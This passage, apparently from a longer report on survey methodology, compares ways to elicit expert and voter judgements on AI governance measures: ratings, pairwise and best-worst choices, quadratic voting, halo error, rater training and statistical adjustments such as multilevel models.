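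Forced choices do not remove an expert's liking for one particular measure. A former auditor who adds two points to audits and none to anything else will favour audits in every format. General support for regulation also remains if it affects some measures more than others. Let *g*ᵢ be the expert's support for regulation and *s*ⱼ the degree to which a measure looks like regulation, so that support adds *g*ᵢ*s*ⱼ to the rating. The difference between the ratings of measures *j* and *l* then includes *g*ᵢ(*s*ⱼ − *s*ₗ). If *s* is 1 for a state licence and −1 for a voluntary code, this is 2*g*ᵢ, twice the effect on either rating alone. A choice between a licence and a code may therefore mostly reflect the expert's view of regulation. Comparing two laws is more likely to show what the expert thinks of the measures themselves.

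Subtracting each expert's average from ordinary ratings also removes *a*ᵢ, so comparison helps most with experts who would have rated both measures 5.

### Pairwise comparison

The simplest comparative question shows two measures and asks which would reduce a stated risk more. The usual way to turn the answers into a single scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each measure a strength *θ*. The probability that an expert picks measure *j* over measure *l* is

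*P* = *e*^*θ*ⱼ / (*e*^*θ*ⱼ + *e*^*θ*ₗ)

which means that

*θ*ⱼ − *θ*ₗ = ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)]

If 70% of experts judge that audits would reduce risk more than registration would, the difference in strength is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 2.20.

Differences in strength add up, so the model can predict the results for pairs that nobody has compared. If 60% of experts prefer registration to background checks on senior staff, registration is 0.41 stronger. Audits should then be about 1.25 stronger than background checks, and 78% of experts should prefer audits.

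Strength reflects how consistently experts prefer one measure to another, so it can be a poor guide to how much risk a measure removes. If every expert thinks audits are slightly better than registration, all of them will choose audits and the estimated difference in strength will be infinite. If 70% think audits are ten times better and 30% think they are slightly worse, the difference will be only 0.85.

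A list of 27 measures contains 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 pairs. An expert who spent 15 seconds on each pair would need almost an hour and a half. Researchers can instead give each expert a random or planned selection of pairs, as long as the selections together link every measure to every other. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings*, for example, introduces a procedure that leaves out some pairs so that it can handle many values.

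Suppose 76 experts, as many as took part in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, each compared 30 pairs. They would make 2,280 choices, or about 6.5 per pair. If most pairs were close and all the choices were independent, the standard error of the difference in strength between any two measures would be about

√[2 / (27 × 6.5 × ¼)] ≈ 0.21

A preference of roughly 60% to 40% would then be distinguishable from chance. The real error would be larger, because an expert who likes audits will favour them in several pairs.

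Adaptive designs use earlier answers to pick the next pair. To place a new measure in an expert's order, a computer can first pair it with the measure in the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the half it belongs in, and so on. This sorts all 27 measures with at most 104 comparisons. An official who needs only an expert's top five can use a knockout tournament. Finding the winner takes 26 comparisons, and each of the next four places takes at most four more, for a total of at most 42. But one careless answer can eliminate a good measure early, so these designs suit careful experts better than tired ones.

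Pairwise comparisons also allow a check for carelessness that a single round of ratings does not. An expert who prefers audits to registration, registration to incident reporting, and incident reporting to audits has given circular answers. Someone who answers at random will do this, on average, in a quarter of sets of three measures, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular.

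### Best-worst choice and ranking

In best-worst choice, which market researchers often call MaxDiff, respondents see a few items at a time and name the best and the worst. For example, an expert might see audits, incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protections, and name audits as best and registration as worst. Audits then rank above the other three, and incident reporting and whistleblower protections both rank above registration. These two answers settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of incident reporting and whistleblower protections unknown.

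With 14 screens of four measures each, an expert would see each of 27 measures about twice and settle the order of up to 70 pairs. Naming the best and worst of *k* measures settles 2*k* − 3 of the *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so the share settled per screen falls as the sets get larger. For eight measures, it is 13 of 28.

A full ranking orders all 351 pairs, but the expert has to keep 27 measures in mind. Sociologists who study what parents value in children have long used a shortened version. People pick the three most desirable of 13 qualities and the single most desirable, then the three least important and the single least important. This sorts the qualities into five groups of 1, 2, 7, 2 and 1, and orders 55 of the 78 pairs. The middle seven stay tied, which matters little to an official who can adopt only three measures.

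### Choosing a fixed number, dividing points and buying votes

The experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues chose ten of 27 measures. This ranks the ten above the other 17, which settles 10 × 17 = 170 of the 351 pairs, but leaves the measures within each group tied.

How many issues respondents can name strongly affects what their answers mean. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. People who accept an alarming statement may therefore not give the issue priority. But the title overstates the result, because a voter who cares about AI and ranks it third would not be counted in the 6%.

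People choosing from a list can also favour the items at the top. In *An evaluation of a cognitive theory of response-order effects in survey measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin used a 1984 experiment in which different groups saw a list of children's qualities in different orders. As they had predicted, people favoured the earlier items, and the tendency was strongest among those with less cognitive sophistication. Experts may be less prone to it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

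Respondents can show how much they prefer one measure to another by dividing a fixed number of points among the measures. An expert might give audits 40 of 100 points, incident reporting 30, registration 20 and whistleblower protections 10. Researchers have tested this format, called cumulative voting, in participatory budgeting, where residents decide how to spend public money. Respondents in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting (2023)* voted both by ranking and by dividing points, then scored how well each method let them express their preferences. Points averaged 7.63 out of ten and ranking 6.06, and 75% preferred points overall. Yet when they considered the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in general, the same people leaned towards a simple, less accurate method over a complex, accurate one. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets? (2025)* describes this trade-off as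 common in the field, since simpler formats take less thought but capture preferences in less detail.

Point allocation rewards exaggeration when respondents want to influence the result. An expert who thinks audits are slightly better than every other measure gets the most influence from 100 points by putting them all on audits. Quadratic voting discourages this by raising the price of each additional vote for the same measure. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting (2014)* analyses the version for public decisions, in which people pay the square of the number of votes they buy. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

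Suppose an expert casts *v*ⱼ votes for measure *j*, and each vote is worth *u*ⱼ to them. To maximize the total of *u*ⱼ*v*ⱼ while keeping the sum of *v*ⱼ² within the budget, the expert should make *v*ⱼ proportional to *u*ⱼ. For example, an expert who values audits three times as much as registration should buy nine votes for audits and three for registration, which costs 81 + 9 = 90 credits.

The usual argument for quadratic voting in elections rests on the same idea, but it also assumes that an extra vote is equally likely to affect the outcome whoever casts it. The 2014 paper shows that this assumption fails when voters act strategically, though the outcome still approaches efficiency as the number of voters grows. In a survey of 76 experts, researchers would have to rely more on the experts' honesty than on that result.

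Unlike a ranking, quadratic voting lets people give several measures the same number of votes. It also lets them vote against a measure. The number of credits has to suit the number of measures. With 100 credits, an expert cannot cast two votes on each of 27 measures, because two votes on one measure take four credits and the total would be 108.

### Experiments comparing ratings with choices

The best-known experiment comparing ratings with rankings was part of the 1980 survey of Americans about 13 qualities in a child. A randomly chosen third of respondents rated the qualities, and the others did the shortened ranking. *The Measurement of Values for Children* analyzes the responses of 973 parents.

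The two formats produced nearly the same average order, with a correlation of 0.966. Both put honesty first and "acting like a child should" last. This is good evidence that ratings are enough for an official who wants only the panel's average order, although the qualities of children probably differ more clearly in importance than promising AI measures do in effect.

Ratings and rankings gave different results for individual parents. All 13 ratings correlated positively with one another, and parents who rated self-direction highly also tended to rate conformity highly (the two underlying factors correlated at 0.678). In the rankings, self-direction and conformity were opposite ends of a single factor. The rankings were also more closely related to the parents' backgrounds. Education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in the ranking factor, but only 27%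 of the variation in the equivalent contrast between ratings.

Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, argued that flat raters caused much of the difference between ratings and rankings. When they removed these people, the rating results looked more like the ranking results. But in their earlier report, removing only those who rated all 13 qualities alike left the correlation between self-direction and conformity almost unchanged. Most of its shift towards −0.47 came from removing people who had rated at least one quality differently from the others.

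Some of that shift is probably an artefact. If people rated two qualities from 1 to 5 at random, the ratings would be uncorrelated, but dropping everyone who gave both the same rating would leave a correlation of −0.25, because only people who favoured one quality would remain. The link between education and self-direction is a better test, since education is not one of the ratings. Krosnick and Alwin found that this link grew in size from 0.15 to 0.35 as they removed flat raters, which supports their explanation.

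Earlier studies found smaller differences, and some favoured ratings. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites research in which rankings were slightly more stable over time but ratings predicted other variables somewhat better. It also cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long as rating. By that estimate, the 11-minute survey by Schuett and colleagues would have taken more than half an hour with rankings.

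Researchers can also combine forced choices with ratings. In two experiments with mail surveys of the general public, some people picked their most and least important values before rating the whole list. They distinguished more between the values than people who only gave ratings, and clustered fewer answers near the top of the scale. Their ratings were also more strongly related to other variables. An AI survey could easily use this procedure, and it would still collect ratings, which a pure ranking does not.

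### Quadratic votes and donations

*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) tested quadratic voting on 3,551 American adults, who gave opinions on ten policies, such as gun control and a border wall with Mexico. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three methods: a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, the same scale with a follow-up question about personal importance, or quadratic voting with a budget of 100 credits.

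They then measured what people would do to support their opinions. Each participant had a chance to win 100 dollars and could promise part of it to a campaign group on guns or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of the participants answered the policy questions again. They could also write to senators about abortion and the minimum wage, and reward or punish another participant for earlier donations.

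On the ordinary scale, answers about gun control clustered at strong support. Many of these supporters donated little, and people who donated little tended to buy fewer votes under quadratic voting. The difference in gun-related donations between the lowest and highest answers was 0.59 standard deviations larger with quadratic votes than with the scale. For the four outcomes measured later, the quadratic coefficients were at least twice as large as the scale's. Adding the importance question to the scale raised the scale's coefficients by at most half, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish the combination's performance from that of the scale alone.

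These coefficients compare the two ends of each scale. Few people spent enough to reach the end of the quadratic scale, so some of its advantage may come from comparing people with more extreme views. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the noise grew along with the signal, possibly because the budget was too small for some people and too large for others.

The equal pay question most resembles a list of popular AI measures because almost everyone strongly supported requiring equal pay for equal work. The rating scale therefore showed little difference between women and men. With quadratic voting, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes cast for the policy. A format that makes respondents trade support for one policy against support for others can evidently uncover differences among people who would all choose "strongly support" on a scale.

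The quadratic method took more time and lost more answers. People needed a 90-second video to learn it, and 6% dropped out, compared with 1% for the other formats. Duplicates and dropouts together removed 10% of the quadratic data and 4% of the data from the other formats. With five extra dropouts per hundred people, a panel of 76 experts would lose about four more people.

A more basic limitation for AI governance is that donations measure how much people care about a policy rather than how well it works. An expert might spend 81 credits on audits out of enthusiasm, and no donation or letter could show that audits prevent disasters.

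### Forced choices at work

Workplace ratings are closer to the problem that Thorndike described, in which an overall impression of a person affects every score. If a manager must say whether an employee is better at planning or at communicating, liking the employee favours neither answer. Brown, Inceoglu and Lin compared ratings with forced choices in *Preventing Rater Biases in 360-Degree Feedback by Forcing Choice* (2016), using assessments of 16 workplace competencies involving 4,675 people. Ratings of supposedly unrelated competencies correlated highly, and forced choices distinguished the competencies better. Some halo could remain in a forced choice, because a general impression cancels out only to the extent that it affects both options equally.

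Evidence from market research also favours forced choices over ratings, but is less persuasive. An article in the trade magazine Quirk's compared best-worst choice with rating scales for measuring personality. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was above 0.80 for every trait with best-worst choice and below 0.70 for most traits with ratings, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

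### The June 2026 voter survey

The largest recent set of forced choices about AI policy comes from voters, not experts. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters from online panels on 10 and 11 June. The Institute, which advocates stronger AI safety rules, wrote the questions. Respondents could always answer "not sure", so the choices were not strictly forced.

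| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Guardrails or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Local data centres with guardrails or without AI rules | 73% | 6% |
| Local data centres with guardrails or none at all | 47% | 38% |
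| No local data centres or ones without AI rules | 57% | 21% |

Support for the ban on more powerful AI was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was guardrails. Support for the ban on data centres fell from 57% to 38% when guardrails were added to the alternative. Quoting any of these figures without naming the alternative would mislead, and the AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition.

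The first three rows can be used to test the Bradley–Terry model. Leaving out people who were not sure, guardrails score ln(66/21) = 1.15 higher than the ban, and the ban scores ln(63/17) = 1.31 higher than no regulation. Adding these differences gives a prediction that 92% of people with a preference would choose guardrails over no regulation, close to the 91% the survey found.

The model does not fit the last three rows. The same calculation predicts that 77% would choose data centres with guardrails over those without AI rules, but 92% did. Both options allow data centres, so a voter only has to decide about the rules, and few people want fewer rules. The model ignores such similarities between options. It could be just as wrong for a list of AI measures that includes two versions of an audit, one stricter than the other.

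Most of these choices are between more regulation and less, so they do not cancel out a voter's general support for regulation. A voter who likes regulation can pick the first option in six of the eight rows, and the ban in a seventh, without thinking about any particular measure. The survey did not ask people to choose between, say, safety tests and whistleblower protections. Asked about each separately, 71% supported safety tests and 69% supported whistleblower protections, so it is unclear which has more support.

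Wording may also have helped the winning options. The AI Policy Institute says it pairs each option with its strongest objection, but the full questions in its *AI Toplines* (2026) are less balanced than that. In the choice between guardrails and no regulation, the text on guardrails mentioned biological weapons and AI that escapes human control, while the text on no regulation mentioned no benefits, such as faster innovation.

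The Institute reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings, and takes this as evidence that wording matters little. But the eight questions also described different policies, so the range mixes the effect of wording with real differences in opinion. In the same survey, 82% to 86% agreed with each of three statements about controlling AI that came without counterarguments, while 55% to 71% supported each of eight proposals that came with arguments on both sides. This gap may also come from the policies as well as the wording.

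A "not sure" option can substantially lower the measured support for a policy. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults conducted a week later, had no such option on its policy ratings. Mandatory disclosure of safety tests and independent review before deployment each got 89% support, and federal power to block a risky system got 80%. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% supported mandatory safety tests and 13% opposed them. Support was 85% among people with an opinion, close to Verasight's figures. The two most popular proposals in Verasight's survey were tied, and a direct choice between them could have shown legislators which one the public would rather have first.

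### Costs of forcing an order

An expert who believes that all 27 measures are equally good cannot say so in a ranking without ties. If 76 such experts ranked the measures at random, each measure would have an expected average rank of 14, but chance would typically spread the actual averages from about 12.2 to 15.8. The published list would still have a top and a bottom measure, and readers might take both positions seriously. Allowing ties, or an answer of "about the same", avoids this problem but lets tired experts skip the hard comparisons.

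Rankings also discard the size and direction of the expected effects. An expert who expects audits to cut the risk by 30% and registration by 20% gives the same order as one who expects cuts of 0.3% and 0.2%. An expert who thinks both would increase the risk, but registration more, would also rank audits first, so a government could adopt the top five measures on the list and make things worse.

A less obvious cost affects the statistics. Each expert's ranks add up to the same total, so if one measure moves up, another has to move down. If *k* ranks each have variance *σ*² across experts and their average correlation is *r̄*, then the variance of the total is

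*kσ*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*r̄σ*² = 0

and therefore *r̄* = −1/(*k* − 1). The average correlation is −0.33 for four measures, −0.08 for 13 and −0.04 for 27, whatever the experts believe. The average correlation between measures is therefore useless as an index of halo in rankings. Ordinary factor analysis fails as well, because anyone who knows 26 of an expert's ranks can work out the last one. Ratings acquire the same defect when an analyst subtracts each expert's average from them.

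The opposition between self-direction and conformity in the parents' rankings may be partly due to this constraint. With 13 qualities, the built-in correlation is weak on average, but it can be stronger for particular pairs. Rankings from a panel of AI governance experts might similarly suggest a conflict between supporters of licensing and supporters of incident reporting, even when most of the experts want both.

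### Fixing the ranking to real effects

Researchers can recover part of the lost information by adding "no new measure" to the list. In the Bradley–Terry model, they set the strength of this item at zero, so a measure has positive strength if most experts would expect it to do better than no new measure. If 80% of experts think registration would reduce the risk more than no new measure would, registration has a strength of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. An expert who thinks a measure is harmful can rank it below "no new measure".

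Best-worst surveys can include a follow-up question to find out whether people consider the items important at all. Sawtooth Software, which sells survey tools, describes a version that lets people say after each screen that none of the four items are important, or that only some are. Sawtooth tested it on features of fast-food drive-throughs. For AI, the question could be whether all, some or none of the four measures would reduce the risk.

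Adding a "no new measure" option lets general support for regulation affect the results again, because comparing audits with nothing is a judgement about regulation as well as about audits. An expert who favours regulation may rank all 27 measures above that option, and one who opposes it may rank them all below. The two can still agree on the order of the measures, so an official can learn which ones they would choose first even though they disagree about whether to regulate.

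"No new measure" fixes the zero point but not the size of the effects. For that, experts can estimate the change in probability for a few anchor measures, ideally one near the top of the ranking, one in the middle and one near the bottom. Suppose the median expert expects audits to cut the risk by 20% and registration by 5%, that audits are 0.85 stronger, and that incident reporting lies 0.5 above registration. If effects rise in a straight line with strength, incident reporting should cut the risk by about 14%. If they rise by a constant proportion, the figure is

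5% × (20/5)^(0.5/0.85) ≈ 11%

A direct estimate for incident reporting, the middle anchor, would help show which curve fits better. Both curves may fit poorly, because strength depends on both how much experts agree and how large they think the effects are.

The ranking question has to be about the same outcome as the anchors. In the nuclear study by Williams and colleagues, experts preferred the test ban to the AI framework but expected the ban to reduce the risk only half as much, so anchoring a ranking of their preferences would have overestimated the ban's effect. No published study appears to have anchored a ranking of AI governance measures. Such a study would need three careful probability estimates from each expert instead of 27, leaving more time for each.

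## Questionnaire design and statistical adjustment

An official who needs to know how large each measure's effect is still depends on experts judging each measure separately. Researchers can make those judgements more informative by changing the questionnaire or adjusting the answers afterwards. The evidence for these remedies comes mainly from consumer surveys, job appraisals and the review of scientific papers, and nobody appears to have tested them on experts judging AI governance measures.

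### Shorter lists in random order

Asking each expert to rate fewer measures reduces fatigue. If each of 60 experts rates ten of 30 measures, every measure still gets 20 ratings on average. Software should pick the ten at random. Saeri and colleagues let experts rate only the AI risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and they acknowledge that experts may be unusually worried about their own area. If auditors chose to rate audits and lawyers chose liability rules, nobody could tell whether a measure scored higher because it was better or because its raters were more enthusiastic. Random selection avoids this problem, but some experts will get measures they know little about, so the questionnaire needs a "don't know" option.

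Short lists also give people less sense of the range of items. Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022), in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, asked 200 online workers to imagine 1,000 job applicants and sort some of their scores into five bands, from the bottom fifth to the top fifth, without any information about how the scores varied. Workers who saw five scores were off by an average of 1.14 bands, compared with 0.84 for those who saw 20. The second group could go back and correct early answers, but their errors were still larger on the first page (0.95) than on the last (0.74). This finding applies more to ratings such as "very effective" than to estimates of a percentage cut in risk, which don't depend on what else is on the list.

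Longer lists may even reduce halo. Wirtz (2001), in *Improving the measurement of customer satisfaction*, found less halo when customers rated many attributes of a service than when they rated few, at least on a standard satisfaction scale. Wirtz (2003), in *Halo in customer satisfaction measures*, found the same. These results seem to conflict with the research on satisficing, though less halo need not mean more accurate ratings. One compromise would be to have every expert read all 30 definitions but rate only ten measures.

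Randomising the order of the measures keeps fatigue from systematically favouring or harming any of them, because the same ones no longer always come last, but experts still get just as tired. It is less clear that rearranging questions reduces halo. *Halo Effects in Consumer Surveys* (Lüttin, 2012), a master's thesis that reviews the research, calls the results inconclusive. In Lüttin's own experiment on smartphones, mixing up the items and showing them on separate screens both reduced halo, but Lüttin measured halo mainly by counting identical answers, which could equally reflect straightlining.

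### Rating one criterion at a time

Surveys often ask several questions about each measure, such as how well it would work, how much it would cost and whether a legislature would pass it. An expert who likes audits may answer all three favourably. If the expert instead rates every measure's effect before rating any measure's cost, they naturally compare audits with other measures, such as incident reporting, and answer the two questions about audits some time apart.

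Lüttin describes two studies from the early 1970s in which people rated brands of toothpaste. Both found less halo when people rated all the brands on one attribute before moving to the next. A 1987 study of shops reported less halo for familiar shops and important attributes, but did not find that this order reduced halo.

Even if this arrangement works, it only reduces the effect of an expert's liking for a particular measure. General support for regulation can raise all thirty effectiveness ratings just as easily, and repeating the same question thirty times on a long page makes straightlining more likely.

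A stronger version gives different criteria to different experts. Wang and colleagues analysed a mathematical model in which two evaluators, either of whom may be biased against some applicants, judge two attributes. Assigning each evaluator one attribute never increased the chance of picking the wrong applicant when the bias affected only one attribute, but could increase it when the bias affected both. An expert's general support for a measure probably affects their ratings on most criteria, so researchers can't assume that dividing the criteria among experts will do no harm.

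### Definitions, answer options and general support

Concrete definitions stop experts from imagining different measures and leave them less to fill in from a general impression. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* (Beckwith, Kassarjian and Lehmann) lists ambiguous or subjective attributes among the conditions that seem to increase halo, but describes these as candidates rather than proven causes. Audits, for example, might be defined as follows: "From 2028, a company may not release a model above a stated size until an auditor chosen by the regulator has tested it for 60 days, and the regulator can block the release." However, the answers then apply only to this version of audits.

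The answer options should include "no effect" and "increases risk". On a scale from "slightly effective" to "extremely effective", a sceptic has to rate every measure as at least slightly effective. In the nuclear study, about two-fifths of experts expected some of the treaties to have no effect. "Don't know" has to be a separate option, so that experts who don't know what a measure would do aren't counted with those who are sure it would do nothing.

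Experts can also express uncertainty by spreading points across possible outcomes. Saeri and colleagues had each expert divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For governance measures, the levels could be sizes of effect. An expert who thinks audits have a one-in-three chance of greatly reducing risk, and otherwise do nothing, would put 33 points on a large reduction and 67 on no effect.

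A separate question about experts' general support for AI governance lets researchers check whether the ratings follow that attitude, though it doesn't prevent halo error. Asking it early might remind experts of their overall view just before they rate the measures. Lüttin cites advice to put overall ratings last, but then the preceding answers may influence the overall one. Asking the question in a separate session reduces both problems.

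The stated purpose of a survey may also affect halo. Wirtz found less halo when customers thought their ratings would help improve a service than when they thought they were evaluating it. Researchers could tell AI experts that officials will use the answers to choose between measures, not to decide whether to regulate at all.

### Written mechanisms and smaller judgements

Researchers can ask experts to explain in a sentence or two how a measure would prevent the harm before they rate it. This makes it harder to repeat the previous rating, and an expert who likes audits in general has to think about what an audit would do about the particular harm. The approach is plausible but almost untested. Saeri and colleagues invited written reasons but had no comparison group that gave ratings alone. Writing reasons could also distort ratings if a vivid story makes an unlikely mechanism seem probable.

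In a more structured version, experts give a number for each step. An expert might think that 60% of the risk comes from models the law covers, that an auditor has a 50% chance of noticing the danger, and that someone then has a 70% chance of stopping the release. Audits would cut the risk by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%. An official can use the separate estimates to decide whether to spend money on better auditors or on stronger powers to block a release.

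*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) found that breaking up an estimate in this way helps only with some problems. In a reanalysis of two published studies, it improved accuracy for nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not for six others. It also helped with extreme and uncertain values in the paper's own experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates. The baseline probability of a catastrophe may be both extreme and uncertain, but a percentage cut in risk from audits is only uncertain.

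Decomposition can also bias estimates. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review on an online forum, cites several writers who argue that multiplying steps together reliably underestimates probabilities. Small errors compound, so if each of the three numbers is a tenth too low, the product is 27% too low. People also tend to leave out other routes to the same result. For example, audits might deter a company from building a dangerous model, but the calculation above omits this effect.

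Wang and colleagues cite research in which simple averages of separate scores were often at least as accurate as an evaluator's own overall judgement. This gives some support for combining scores with a formula, although the formula will miss any factor that its designers did not think to include.

### Training raters

Psychologists have tried to train raters to avoid halo error, with discouraging results. In error training, raters learn what halo and leniency are and are warned against both. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) compared this with accuracy training in an experiment with 108 people. Error training reduced halo but did not make the ratings more accurate. Accuracy training made them more accurate, but people who had both kinds were less accurate than those who had accuracy training alone.

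Earlier studies summarised in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* also found that error training reduced common rating errors but had virtually no effect on accuracy, and that changing the rating format did little good either. People who learn that similar scores are a mistake may simply spread their scores out. Telling AI experts not to rate every measure alike would probably improve every index of differentiation without adding any information.

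Frame-of-reference training, in which raters learn shared standards by scoring examples and comparing their scores with correct ones, has a better record. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined over four times as many studies as a 1994 review and concluded that this training improves accuracy. *Rater training*, a later experiment, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, but warned that weak control groups had made it too easy for earlier studies to find a benefit. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to this training or none before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect, though the results leaned in its favour and the trial was small.

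Nobody can give AI experts the correct answers about which measures would prevent a catastrophe. The experts could practise by rating safety rules whose effects researchers have measured, such as seat-belt laws, but it is unknown whether this would make them better at rating AI governance measures.

### Subtracting each expert's average

Once the answers are in, the simplest adjustment is to subtract each expert's average from that expert's answers, which removes the general level in the rating model. Suppose three experts each assess two of three measures, estimating the percentage by which each measure would cut risk.

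| | Audits | Incident reporting | Registration | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert E | not shown | 40 | 36 | 38 |
| Expert F | 14 | 10 | not shown | 12 |
| Expert G | 24 | not shown | 16 | 20 |
| Average answer | 19 | 25 | 26 | |
| Average after subtraction | +3 | 0 | −3 | |

The average answers rank registration first and audits last, although no expert ranks them that way. This happens because E, who expects large effects from every measure, happened not to rate audits. After subtraction, the order is audits, incident reporting, registration, which fits all three experts' answers. If everyone had rated all three measures, subtraction would have lowered each measure's average by the same amount and left the order unchanged. Subtraction therefore affects a panel's ranking mainly when experts rate different measures.

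Subtracting each expert's average can also remove information that an official needs. Suppose expert H expects audits, incident reporting and registration to cut the risk by 30%, 32% and 28%. Expert J expects cuts of 0%, 2% and −2%, where the negative number means that registration would slightly increase the risk. After subtraction, both experts' answers are 0, 2 and −2. The adjusted answers no longer show that H expects all three measures to work, which is the most important fact in the original data if H is right.

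In marketing, the halo that subtraction removes can itself be worth measuring. Lüttin describes a study of household products that isolated halo with a similar adjustment and treated its size as a sign of each brand's value.

Subtraction does not remove the effect of an expert's liking for a particular measure. Beckwith and colleagues point out that if people overrate what they favour, averages will be most inflated for popular items, because more people favour them. If most of a panel likes audits and only a few members like registration, the ratings will still overstate the advantage of audits after subtraction.

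### Standardising each expert's spread

Some analysts go further and divide the result by the standard deviation of the expert's answers:

*z*ᵢⱼ = (*x*ᵢⱼ − *x̄*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ

This correction is appropriate when experts hold the same views but stretch or compress the scale, as reviewers do in a simulation in *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022). It distorts the ratings when an expert gives nearly equal answers.

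| | Audits | Incident reporting | Registration | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert K | 50 | 30 | 10 | 16.3 |
| Expert L | 20 | 20 | 21 | 0.47 |
| Average answer | 35 | 25 | 15.5 | |
| Average after standardising | 0.26 | −0.35 | 0.09 | |

L's extra point for registration may be a slip. Standardising divides it by 0.47, which turns it into a gap of 2.1 units, while K's 20-point gap between incident reporting and registration becomes only 1.2 units. Registration therefore overtakes incident reporting. In general, noise of *σ* points becomes *σ* / *s*ᵢ after standardising, so the experts who distinguished least between measures contribute the most noise. If an expert gave the same answer every time, the standard deviation is zero and the formula fails. L may also believe that the three measures are about equally good, and standardised scores can't represent that view.

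John Langford, a programme chair of a machine-learning conference in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful" (quoted in Wang and Shah, 2018, *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*). Part of the difficulty is that each reviewer scores few papers, which leaves little data for estimating their typical score or spread.

Wang and Shah proved that keeping only each expert's ranking, as analysts who distrust the scores might do, discards useful information. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score a different paper, assigned at random. Neither reviewer produces a ranking, so an analyst who ignores the scores can only guess at random which paper is better. The analyst can do better by choosing the higher-scored paper with a probability that rises above one half as the gap between the scores widens. This works however distorted the reviewers' scales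 are, provided that each reviewer gives better papers higher scores. The proof guarantees some improvement, but it may be tiny.

### Estimating expert levels and measure effects together

Subtracting each expert's average from the ratings by E, F and G put the measures in the right order but made the gaps between them too small. All the answers are consistent with a four-point gap between audits and incident reporting and another between incident reporting and registration, but the adjusted averages have gaps of three. F's average came from the two best measures, so subtracting it lowered their scores too much. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) describes the same problem at conferences, where a reviewer's scores reflect both personal style and the mix of papers.

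A model that estimates expert levels and measure effects together avoids this by finding the values that best reproduce the answers. With G as the reference point, estimates of 24 for audits, 20 for incident reporting and 16 for registration, with E rating 20 points higher than G and F 10 points lower, reproduce all six answers exactly. The method requires overlap in the measures that experts rate. If one group of experts saw only laws and another saw only voluntary codes, no model could tell whether higher ratings came from more generous experts or better measures.

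A multilevel model adds the assumption that the measures' effects follow a bell curve, and so do the experts' levels. It estimates how wide each curve is, then pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. With *n* ratings of each measure, a variance of *σ*ᵦ² between measures and a leftover variance of *σ*ᵣ², the model keeps roughly this share of a measure's observed advantage:

*nσ*ᵦ² / (*nσ*ᵦ² + *σ*ᵣ²)

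In the survey of 50 practices for AGI labs, the variance between practices was about 0.09 after allowing for chance, and the remaining variance was about 0.69. With 20 ratings per practice, the model would keep 72% of a practice's lead over the average, so a practice that scored 0.5 points above average would get an estimate of 0.36 points above average. This adjustment is needed because measures at the top of any list are there partly because the sampled experts happened to favor them. The model also estimates each expert's overall rating level, so the analysis retains an expert's belief that every measure would work.

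Raters' general levels vary more in some tasks than in others. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) fitted a model of this kind to scores from NeurIPS 2014, a machine-learning conference. The variance was 1.28 for differences between papers, 0.24 for reviewers' general levels and 1.27 for their subjective opinions of particular papers, so removing the general levels removed only 9% of the variation. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) used the same approach on ratings of review quality. The variance of the raters' general levels was about 45% of the variance in quality, and 78% when the raters were the papers' authors, compared with 19% in the NeurIPS data. General levels may matter more when standards are vague or raters have a stake in the result, and both conditions are common in AI governance.

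No such model can correct a bias that the whole panel shares or recover differences between measures that all received the top rating. Researchers could add general support as a predictor and estimate what the ratings would be without it, but *Difficulties in the Statistical Control of Halo* objects that this also removes real differences. *Control of Halo Error. A Multiple Regression Approach* (1985) repeats the objection and proposes treating halo as a suppressor, a variable that improves a prediction by absorbing irrelevant variation in another predictor. That requires an outcome to predict, which AI governance lacks. *Statistical control of halo* (Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell, 1982) replies to critics of the original method, but according to Lüttin, Landy's team had itself advised using the adjusted scores only to supplement the raw ones.

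### A proposed protocol for 30 measures and 60 experts

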